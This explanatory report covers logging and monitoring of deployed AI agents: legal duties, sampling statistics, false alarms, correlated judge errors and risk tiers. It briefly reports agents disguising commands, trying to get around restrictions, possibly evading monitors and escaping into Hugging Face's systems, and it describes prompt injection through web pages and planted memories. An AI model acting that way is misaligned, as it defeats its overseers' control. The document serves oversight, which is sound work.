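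Monitoring on this scale also lets a company compare models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model, and it would also fall if Astra were better at misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI also announces in the overview that it is deploying misalignment monitoring broadly.

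### Why a retailer would find it harder

Few businesses have the advantages OpenAI has in monitoring its own agents. OpenAI runs the models, so it can use probes and read the full reasoning. The retailer rents its model and would depend on its provider for both.

OpenAI can also tell employees which coding tools to use, and most of the traffic it reported on in March came through a small number of standard set-ups. A typical business has AI in its customer service, accounting software and office programs, often from different suppliers with different logs. The business has to connect each system separately, and some routes bypass every gateway.

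The harms also differ in whether logs would reveal them. Several of the things OpenAI found, such as disguised commands and attempts to get around restrictions, are visible in the agent's own actions. But when a fraudster contacts the retailer, the agent may do exactly what it should, given what the customer said. Recording every token wouldn't reveal whether the kettle really arrived broken.

The people who receive the alerts also differ. OpenAI's alerts go to safety and security teams that understand the models and can pause a run. A retailer's night shift might be one person who can switch the agent off but can't tell whether an alert is real. And because the retailer would be recording its customers' words as well as its employees', laws and contracts may limit what it can keep.

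Because the retailer's agent runs no commands, the retailer could route every tool call through one gateway and record them all, with their arguments and results, for a few dollars a day. This would give it a complete record of what the agent did through its tools, but the record would not include what its finance team pasted into a chatbot.

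## When do laws and contracts require logs, and when do they limit them?

Laws and contracts, as well as price, constrain what an organisation logs. Some laws require organisations to record what certain AI systems do. Data protection law limits what they may record about people, and some contracts prohibit a model provider from storing any text.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes a broad duty to log, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit (Annex III lists these uses). Others are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I lists these laws). A customer-service agent that pays refunds would not normally fall into either group. If the retailer also used AI to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, the duty would apply to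 that system.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the system's supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to keep the logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) places the same duty on the organisation that uses the system. Neither the supplier nor the user has to keep logs that only the other holds. If the retailer rented its ranking tool as an online service, the supplier might have the full record of how the tool assessed each applicant, while the retailer had only the scores.

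None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The EU's reasons included delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing systems.

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
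| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only once its design changes significantly |
| Already on the market and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment does not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. But for regulated products, the European Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equal protection, and it must specify those cases by August 2027. It has no such power over Article 26, so an organisation using the product could still have to keep logs after the Commission had limited the supplier's duty.

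The exemption for existing systems could matter more. A ranking tool put on the market in November 2027 would need no logs under the Act as long as its design stayed much the same. A supplier that replaces the language model inside the tool every few months may struggle to claim the exemption.

### Whether "events" means every prompt and response

The text of the EU AI Act does not require a log of every interaction. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, refers to events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, following its performance after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it to monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Such a system must record when each use began and ended, the database it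 searched, any input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The list does not include inputs that matched nothing.

BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide, misreads the list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. That minimum would make little sense for a hiring tool, which has no watchlist to search.

A rule based on purposes can still require keeping a lot of text. Suppose the retailer's ranking tool starts placing applicants with career breaks last. A log of times, model versions and scores would show who ranked low but not why. To find the pattern, an investigator would need the applications and the model's written assessments, or at least a reference to where they are stored.

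*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The hiring tool might therefore also need to record whether a recruiter opened an application before rejecting it. Nobody will know whether regulators accept this reading of the Act until they begin to enforce Article 12.

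### Broker-dealers' records

Financial firms have had to keep records for much longer. A US rule dating from 1935 requires broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep the communications they send and receive that relate to their "business as such". *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (Saurack, 2026) gives the usual retention period as at least three years. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), applies its rules to AI as it does to any other technology.

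FINRA's specific advice on AI is less strict. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, encourages firms to consider monitoring prompts, responses and outputs, and tracking which model version they used and when. The monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs". Firms that use agents may also wish to consider how to track the agents' actions and decisions. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post on agents, warns that complicated, multi-step reasoning makes outcomes hard to trace, but adds that the post creates no new requirements.

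The report for 2027, published in December 2026, is more concrete about agents. Its suggestions include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and narrow access that excludes trading and payment systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

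Regulators have not decided whether an employee's prompt counts as a communication. *AI Prompts and Responses*, by Diamond and Sheridan, gives reasons why firms might not have to keep prompts. A prompt may be more like a database search or a spreadsheet instruction, which firms generally don't have to keep. A prompt about compliance might also fall outside the "business as such", although a broker-dealer that made a similar argument about text messages lost in court in February 2026.

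On the other side, a chatbot exchange reads like correspondence and goes to an outside company. The most convincing reason to keep it is that it may be the only evidence of how the firm reached a decision. In Diamond and Sheridan's invented example, a compliance officer drafts a supervisory procedure with a personal ChatGPT account and doesn't save the exchange. The procedure lacks key elements, and when FINRA asks who wrote it, the firm has no record of the exchange to produce.

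FINRA holds firms responsible for messages that AI writes to customers and expects firms to retain those messages under existing rules. For everything else, firms must judge the risk themselves. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reported in August that neither the SEC nor FINRA had set retention rules specific to AI. According to Saurack, legal advisers are telling firms to treat logs of prompts and outputs as business records anyway.

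### Data protection and employees

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to logs that contain information about an identifiable person, which would include logs of nearly all the retailer's conversations with European customers. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. It also bars organisations from keeping the data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires, though the regulation doesn't set a number of days.

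This doesn't forbid logging every interaction, but the retailer has to justify what it keeps for each purpose. Staff investigating a disputed refund need the order number, the amount and what the customer said, but they can count refunds without keeping any text. Free text is harder to justify because customers include details nobody asked for. If someone was scalded when the kettle's handle broke off, the complaint may describe the injury. The GDPR allows organisations to process health data only on additional grounds, so a retailer that logs every message by default will collect sensitive data it didn't plan for.

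The AI Act does not override these limits, and the European Union's amendment confirms that data protection law still applies. A legal duty to log gives an organisation a lawful basis for recording the events that the law requires, but not for recording other useful data. Guidance such as the six cyber agencies' advice to monitor all agent operations does not create a legal duty. Because "events" is vague, an organisation could keep too little for one regulator and too much for another.

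Employers face further limits when they log employees' AI use. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employer that had read a sales engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they had not established whether the employer had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring. Employers may monitor employees, but the court's tests include whether they gave advance notice, how far the monitoring goes, and whether a less intrusive method would work. In Germany, an employer with a works council also needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' conduct or performance.

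A monitoring tool can itself become a regulated system. The AI Act's high-risk uses include AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. If the retailer used its automatic judge to rate staff by their prompts, it might have to keep logs of the judge's operation.

### When the model provider keeps nothing

Many business customers don't want a model provider to store their text. According to its 2025 developer documentation, OpenAI kept prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse. Customers could get OpenAI's approval for "zero data retention", which excluded their text from those logs. Anthropic offered similar agreements.

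The provider must still process the text to answer it, so it can check every exchange in real time and refuse the harmful ones. It may also keep some data from these checks. Anthropic's terms allowed it to retain its safety classifiers' results, and OpenAI kept any image that its scanner identified as child sexual abuse material so that a person could review it.

However, the provider can no longer reread the text. If it discovers a new kind of attack in June, it can't search May's traffic for earlier cases. An investigator who has the alert but not the conversation can't tell whether the alert was false, which also makes it hard to measure the false positive rate for these customers.

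Misuse spread over many sessions is even harder to detect. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had divided cyberattacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. Investigators would have had far less evidence to connect if they had only a list of verdicts, most of them "harmless".

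The customer then has to do much of the detection. If the retailer signed such a contract, its own logs might hold the only remaining copy of the text. An honest retailer may handle detection well, but a criminal firm would benefit from the same contract, so providers have good reason to vet customers who ask for one.

### ChatGPT conversations as evidence

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their AI products. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations to see how the chatbot reproduced its articles, and it worried that users who had obtained articles this way would delete their conversations. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

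OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them. The order affected consumer versions of ChatGPT and much of the traffic from developers, but not customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their text. OpenAI said it held the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

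The two sides also disagreed about how much OpenAI should hand over. The news organisations wanted 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that 99.99 per cent of the sample, all but about 2,000 conversations, had nothing to do with the case.

In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 Judge Stein upheld that decision. Conversations without copied journalism could still matter, because they bore on OpenAI's fair use defence. The judges relied on the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who could see the logs to protect users.

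The retailer's logs could become evidence too. In the US, an organisation that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, so it cannot always keep a promise to delete conversations after 30 days. Employees' exchanges with chatbots can also be revealed in court. Diamond and Sheridan cite *United States v. Heppner*, in which a federal court found in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect documents obtained from a generative AI system, even if their owner later gave them to a lawyer.

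### Breaches of the log store

A log store puts in one place data that would otherwise be spread across many conversations and machines. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek secured it after Wiz told the company. The keys may have been more dangerous than the chats because an intruder can use them to enter other systems. An agent's tool calls may also contain such keys.

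A breach can do harm even when the stolen data includes no conversations. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken data about some of its developer customers from Mixpanel, an analytics supplier. The data included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts or responses. These details would still help a criminal write a convincing fraudulent email. US broker-dealers must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to customers' personal data, and Saurack notes that this includes breaches at a supplier. A firm that sends its logs to an outside service therefore has to plan for a breach there.

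### Ways to keep less

**Metadata only.** OpenTelemetry's defaults come close to logging only metadata, since they leave out the text of messages and tool calls. They call for the type of operation, the provider and the model, and they recommend token counts and the reason the model stopped. For the kettle refund, the default records might show which model was used, and that it processed 2,140 tokens, generated 85 and stopped to call the refund tool. Staff couldn't identify a fraudulent refund from that. If the retailer also recorded the order number and the amount, staff could check who had placed the order, and the retailer wouldn't have to store anything the customer wrote.

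Redaction software can replace names, addresses and card numbers before the text is stored, but it will miss some. If each of the retailer's million daily sessions contained three such details and the software caught 99 per cent of them, 30,000 a day would remain in the log. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the software replaced every customer number with the word "customer", nobody could see from the log that one person had received a refund on another's order. Replacing each customer's number with a consistent code of its own would keep the mismatch visible, but the GDPR still treats such data as personal as long as the retailer can reverse the code.

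**Short retention.** If the retailer deleted conversations after 30 days instead of a year, a thief who copied its logs would get 30 million sessions instead of 365 million. But harm that develops slowly would be harder to trace. If a false note in the agent's memory led to a bad refund 40 days after the agent saved it, the record of the session that produced the note would be gone. Thirty days would also be less than the AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems.

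**Restricted access.** The retailer could keep everything, let most staff search only the metadata, and require a second person's approval before anyone opens a conversation. This preserves the most evidence but would slow investigations, and night-shift staff might have to act on an alert without reading what caused it. It offers no protection against a court order and little against an intruder who takes over an administrator's account.

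*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for summarising many conversations together. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system groups similar summaries, gives each group a title and description, and drops groups with too few users or conversations. At the retailer, an analyst might see a group called "refunds for broken kettles" and its size, without opening any of the conversations.

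In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic also used it to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. No single conversation in the network broke the company's usage policy, so checking each conversation separately would probably have missed it.

Dropping small groups protects individuals, but it also hides rare harm. The retailer's ten seriously harmful sessions a day might fall below the minimum group size, or be lost in a large group of ordinary refund requests. A fraudster's polite message could be summarised as "customer asks for a refund", which would be accurate but wouldn't help an investigator. Clio also needs the original text to write the summaries, so an organisation that wants to store no conversations would have to summarise each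 one before discarding it.

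## How much does partial logging catch?

An organisation can also keep less by logging only some of its sessions. How many harmful sessions the log captures depends on how many sessions it includes, how the organisation chooses them and how often the harm happens. If the invented retailer logged a random 1 per cent of its sessions, it would capture one of the day's ten seriously harmful sessions on only about one day in ten. If it logged a well-chosen 3 per cent, it could capture eight of the ten.

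### Random samples

Suppose the retailer logs a random share *s* of its sessions, and *k* sessions are harmful. The log misses any particular harmful session with probability 1 − *s*. If the retailer selects each session independently, the log misses all *k* with probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance of capturing at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a random 1 per cent of sessions are logged and ten sessions a day are harmful, the chance of logging at least one harmful session in a day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Over 30 days there are 300 harmful sessions, and the chance of logging at least one rises to 95 per cent.

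| Share logged | Chance of capturing a single harmful session | At least one of 10 (a day) | At least one of 300 (30 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random samples therefore suit problems that keep happening. If the agent quotes the wrong returns deadline in one session in 200, it does so 5,000 times a day, and a 1 per cent sample would contain about 50 of those cases each day. That is plenty for staff to notice the mistake, estimate how common it is and correct it.

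Sampling is less likely to catch a grave event that happens only once. If the agent emails the whole customer list to a stranger, a 1 per cent sample has a 1 per cent chance of including that session, and sampling for longer doesn't improve that chance. To have a 95 per cent chance of capturing it, the retailer would have to log 95 per cent of sessions. Even when harm does recur, a small sample leaves most victims unidentified. The 30-day sample would contain about three of the 300 harmful sessions, and the retailer couldn't use it to find the customers affected by the rest.

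Harm that spans several sessions is even harder to capture. Suppose a fraudster plants a false note in the agent's memory in one session and uses it in another. A 1 per cent sample of sessions would include both only one time in 10,000. The retailer could instead log every session from 1 per cent of its customers, which would raise the chance to one in 100. But if one fraudster were behind all the harmful sessions, that log would capture all of them or none, and the chance of capturing any would stay at one in 100 for as long as the retailer sampled the same customers.

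*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a good use of random sampling. The method randomly samples user messages from recent conversations with a deployed model, along with the conversation before each message. A new model responds to each message, and an automatic grader estimates how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs. If the developer releases the new model, the same grader measures real traffic to test those estimates. Sampling this way can show whether a fairly common fault is becoming more or less common. Measuring a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would require a sample of hundreds of thousands of conversations.

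### When a sample contains no harm

Suppose staff read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find nothing seriously wrong. The rule of three says that if *n* random cases include no harm, the true rate of harm is at most about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Here that is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 comes from the same formula as before. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* cases are harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* × *n* is about 3.

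For the retailer, the limit is 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, which is 300 harmful sessions a day. The actual number is ten, but the retailer can't tell that from the sample. If there were 200 a day, about one sample in seven would still contain none. To bring the limit down to ten a day, the retailer would need a sample of 300,000 sessions with no harm in any of them. The limit also assumes that staff recognise harm whenever they read it. If they notice only half of it, the limit doubles to 600.

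Tests before release have the same weakness. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces an unsafe response one time in a million, while testers can afford ten responses per prompt. Ten safe responses are consistent with an unsafe rate as high as 26 per cent. (The rule of three would give 30 per cent, but it is accurate only for samples larger than about 30.)

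Importance sampling can estimate how often such rare events occur using far fewer responses. Researchers build an unsafe version of the model, which often produces harmful responses, and weight each response by how likely the original model was to produce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found the method accurate and efficient, and concluded that harmful responses too rare to appear in ordinary tests would still occur when a model is deployed at scale. The retailer could rarely use this method itself, since it rents its model and would need an unsafe version of it. The researchers also tested a fixed set of prompts, so their estimates don't cover new prompts that a fraudster might write.

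### Logging the riskiest sessions

The retailer can do much better if it knows where harm is likely. Refunds occur in 2 per cent of its sessions, or 20,000 a day. Suppose these include eight of the ten harmful sessions. If the retailer logs every refund session and 1 per cent of the other 980,000, it records 29,800 sessions a day, about 3 per cent of the total, and captures about eight harmful ones. A random sample of the same size captures about one every three days.

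This result depends on ranking the risks correctly, as the table shows.

| Harmful sessions that involve refunds | Captured by the targeted log | Captured by a random log of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 of 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The targeted log captures more harm than the random one whenever refunds account for more than 2 per cent of the harm, which is their share of sessions. So even a fairly poor ranking is better than none. But the targeted log could mislead the retailer. If only two of the ten harmful sessions involved refunds, staff would find those two each day and might decide that refund fraud was the main problem, while the agent might be emailing customers' addresses to strangers in the other eight.

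The 1 per cent sample of other sessions guards against this mistake. If eight harmful sessions a day occur outside refunds, the sample has a 91 per cent chance of capturing at least one within 30 days, while a log of refunds alone would capture none.

A targeted log also makes harm look more common than it is. In the original example, one logged session in 3,700 is harmful, compared with one in 100,000 overall. Staff can correct for this by weighting each logged session by the inverse of its chance of selection, so that a refund session counts once and any other session counts 100 times. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for online platforms that combines targeting with probability sampling. The system uses machine learning to guide which content it samples, labels the sample with a language model, and produces daily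 estimates with confidence intervals. Such estimates vary widely when harm is very rare, because a single logged harmful session outside refunds would add 100 harmful sessions to the retailer's estimate for that day.

In this example, a refund session is nearly 200 times as likely to be harmful as any other session, but few warning signs are that informative. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

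Suppose the same ratio held for serious harm, and one in twenty of the retailer's sessions showed such a change of mood. Logging all 50,000 of those sessions would capture about one of the ten harmful ones, compared with an average of 0.5 for a random sample of the same size. A change of mood is more useful for finding faults that nobody thought to look for. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and the macro it wrote deleted entire rows. The mistake came to light only when the user complained. A fraudster who receives somebody else's refund has no reason to complain, so this method would probably miss that session.

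### Deciding at the start of a task or at the end

Many logging systems decide whether to keep a session's record when the session opens, which OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* calls head sampling. The usual method decides from the trace's identifier and a chosen percentage, which keeps whole traces together. It is simple and efficient, but it can't select sessions based on what happens later in them, so the retailer can't use it to pick out sessions that end in a refund.

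With tail sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace once it is complete or nearly so. The retailer could then keep every session with a refund, an error or a high score from an automatic check. Its software would have to hold the records of every open session, link those that come from different machines, and recognise when a session is over.

Holding the records would be easy for the retailer. About 12 sessions start each second, so if each lasts ten minutes, about 7,000 are open at once, with a total of 280 megabytes of text. Much larger systems may need dozens or hundreds of machines, according to OpenTelemetry, and a sampler that can't keep up may have to switch to a simpler method. That could happen during a traffic surge caused by an attack, when the retailer most needs the full traces.

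The end of a session is harder to recognise. A customer may stop typing for an hour and then return to ask for the refund. If the software has already closed and discarded the trace, the log will contain the refund without the conversation that led to it. Some harm also becomes known much later, as when a customer complains after three weeks that the refund went to someone else.

The retailer could avoid both problems by keeping everything for 30 days and then deciding what to keep longer, if data protection law allows it. At the assumed price of plain storage, this would cost about $24 a month. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and says it may not be worthwhile at tens of small traces a second or fewer. At 12 sessions a second, the retailer has little reason to sample just to save storage. It has better reasons to limit how much it checks and reads,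 and how much personal data it holds.

Tail sampling can also reduce repetition. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in Train-Ticket, a test system of many small services, 24.3 per cent of the routes that requests took through the software accounted for 82.3 per cent of all traces. A random sample of such traffic consists mostly of near-copies and misses many of the rare routes, whereas a tail sampler could keep a few traces from each route. However, a fraudulent refund may take the same route as an honest one, with an order lookup, a refund and a reply, so a rule that favours unusual routes would give it no priority.

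*Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) proposes keeping selected steps of a trace instead of all or none of them. The retailer might keep each refund call and the customer message before it. That would save space, but if a web page had tricked the agent into issuing a refund, the log might not include the page.

Tail sampling can't prevent harm because it waits until the interaction ends. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measured the window in which a monitor can intervene, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the agent carries out the attacker's goal. The typical window was ten messages when the attacker had split the goal into innocent-looking requests, and two messages for prompt injections.

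### From capturing harm to detecting it

Even a complete log is useful only if somebody finds the harm in it. When METR investigated the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, it had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR relied on AI to analyse them and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, or about $300 per transcript. The investigators were still unsure whether the AI's reports were accurate. Yet they had the advantage of knowing from the start that something had gone wrong, whereas the retailer has to find ten harmful sessions among a million that mostly look alike.

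Suppose the retailer checks every session automatically, and the check catches 90 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day it produces nine true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alert in about 1,100 is real. When harm is rare, the false alarm rate limits performance more than the detection rate does. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Catching all ten harmful sessions instead of nine would add one true alert a day. For half of all alerts to be real, the check could wrongly flag only one harmless session in about 110,000.

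Published tests often allow far more false alarms than that. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures how many attacks a monitor catches while flagging fewer than 10 per cent of harmless runs. The best kind of monitor in the paper, which judges what the agent does, scored a harmful run above a harmless one 95 per cent of the time for split-up attacks and 99 per cent of the time for prompt injections. These results are strong, but a 10 per cent false positive rate would give the retailer 100,000 false alarms a day.

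Checking fewer sessions reduces false alarms, and if the retailer chooses them well it loses few true alerts.

| Sessions the retailer checks | True alerts a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 million | 9 | 10,000 |
| Refunds and 1% of the rest, if refunds hold 8 of the 10 harmful sessions | 7 | 300 |
| Refunds and 1% of the rest, if refunds hold 2 of the 10 | 2 | 300 |
| A random 3% | 0.3 | 300 |

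If the ranking is right, the retailer gives up about two true alerts a day and avoids 9,700 false ones. A small team would probably find more real harm this way, because it could read all the alerts.

### Adding another check

The retailer could instead keep checking every session and run a second check on the flagged ones. If the second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about eight true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. One person could skim them all in under four hours.

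It is a strong assumption that the two checks err independently. For example, a customer might paste in a scam email and ask whether the retailer sent it. The session is harmless, but the scam's wording could mislead both checks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models as judges on the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. Together, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

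Choosing better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture.

The effect on the retailer could be large. If two checks each wrongly flag a share *p* of harmless sessions, and their errors have correlation *r*, both wrongly flag a share

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

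With *p* at 1 per cent and *r* at 0.39, this is about 0.4 per cent, which leaves 4,000 false alarms a day instead of 100. Even the least similar pair among the nine judges, with a correlation of 0.16, would leave about 1,700. These figures are only illustrative, because the judges were doing a different task and had error rates far above 1 per cent.

The retailer can measure the overlap on its own traffic cheaply, without labeling any sessions first. It could run both checks on 10,000 random sessions, nearly all of which will be harmless, and count how many both checks flag. The count would be about one if the checks' errors were independent, and about 40 if their correlation were 0.39.

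Shared misses are much harder to find. If both checks pass a harmful session, their verdicts agree, so staff have no reason to look at it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which studies probes inside models, found that contradictions between readouts can establish a minimum for shared error but not a maximum, because errors that are consistent with one another produce no contradiction.

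No published study seems to have measured how much real harm an organisation catches when it logs different shares of a deployed language model's traffic. Researchers would need to know how much harm the monitoring missed. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its own monitor missed in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

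Suppose the retailer's staff confirm nine true alerts in a day, then read 10,000 random sessions that the check didn't flag and find no harm. By the rule of three, the check could still be missing up to about 300 harmful sessions a day, so its detection rate could be anywhere from 3 to 100 per cent. Staff would learn more from simulated attacks, like those OpenAI now uses to test its monitors, but only about the kinds of harm they thought to simulate.

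## How do organisations match monitoring to risk?

Organisations that can't review every interaction with equal care have to decide which ones to review most closely. They usually rate the risk of each action their AI systems can take, sort the actions into risk tiers, and set the monitoring for each tier.

Matching monitoring to risk starts with a list of every AI system and every tool it can call. The list should include assistants that suppliers have added to existing software, and the account each agent acts under. The account matters because a tool that can only read orders under a junior employee's account may be able to change them under an administrator's.

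Staff then rate each action by how much damage it could do if the agent got it wrong, whether it could be undone, whether it gives access to sensitive data, and whether it exposes the agent to material a stranger could have written. A single rating for the whole system would be too crude. The hypothetical retailer's agent can pay out money, so it would count as risky, and all 1 million daily sessions would get the same scrutiny, though only 20,000 include a refund.

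| Tool | Damage from one wrong call | Can staff undo it? | Sensitive data | Untrusted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Low by itself | Nothing to undo, unless the agent passes the details on | Yes | Little |
| Refund | About $40 | Sometimes | Some | None directly |
| Email | A stranger learns a customer's address | No | Yes | None directly |
| Web page reader | Low by itself | Nothing to undo | No | Yes |

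Adding the four ratings to choose a tier can rank a dangerous action too low. Suppose staff score each column from 1 to 3. Email might get 2, 3, 3 and 1, for a total of 9. A tool that cancelled every open order would get 3 for damage and 3 for permanence but perhaps only 1 for each of the others, so its total of 8 would rank it below email. The retailer can avoid this by putting any action that is both severe and irreversible in the top tier, whatever its total.

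Rating actions one at a time also misses risks that arise when they are combined. Reading a web page does no damage by itself, but a hidden instruction on the page can lead to a bad refund two steps later. The retailer therefore needs to know which tools bring in outside material and which later actions that material can influence.

Finally, the organisation decides for each tier what to capture, what to check automatically, what to block, what a person should review, and how long to keep the records.

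### Published criteria

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is the most detailed official guide to this method. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published it for organisations that deploy agents.

IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. A failure has more impact when the agent works in a field that tolerates little error, has access to sensitive data, has access to outside systems, can change data as well as read it, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. A failure is more likely when the agent is free to choose its steps, has a complex task, is exposed to outside systems, is supplied or run by another company, or is part of a complex system, such as several agents working together.

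Outside systems are in both groups because data can leak out through them and attacks can come in. To fetch a page, the retailer's agent sends out a web address, and a manipulated agent could put a customer's details in it. The web page reader's "No" under sensitive data therefore understates the risk unless the retailer limits which addresses the agent can request.

IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. For the retailer, one route would run from the web page to the model and then to the refund tool.

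*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published earlier, in September 2025, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, sets out a similar scheme. Its authors included staff of OpenAI and Microsoft. It covers automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either stops the agent or alerts a person. According to the report, the case for such monitoring grows stronger as the stakes rise, as the agent's actions become harder to reverse, and as its "affordances" (what its design enables it to do) increase. An agent that chooses and chains its own tools and keeps memories between sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

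Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single check catches every kind of failure. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. OpenAI reports a much lower figure for its own monitoring, about 20 per cent of computing, but checking every step takes far more computing than scoring quickly and then looking closely at a few cases.

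The two schemes share their main criteria, and most of what Partnership on AI calls affordances would fall under IMDA's likelihood factors. Both class payments as irreversible. Neither specifies how much weight to give each factor, so two careful companies could apply the same scheme and reach different tiers.

### Logging, alerts and responses

IMDA supports the basic reason for having tiers, stating that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It advises organisations to decide first what their monitoring is for, such as stopping failures as they happen or finding faults afterwards, and to prioritise high-risk activities such as changing database records and moving money.

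An organisation can follow both this advice and the six cyber agencies' call to monitor all agent operations by logging widely and saving close scrutiny for the higher tiers. IMDA also advises organisations that use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to log every action it takes.

IMDA suggests using fixed thresholds, statistical detection of unusual behaviour, and agents that monitor other agents to raise alerts. A fixed threshold might trigger an alert on an attempt at unauthorised access, or on too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Each organisation has to choose how many calls and how long a period. The retailer might raise an alert at the third refund call in one session, since few honest customers need three.

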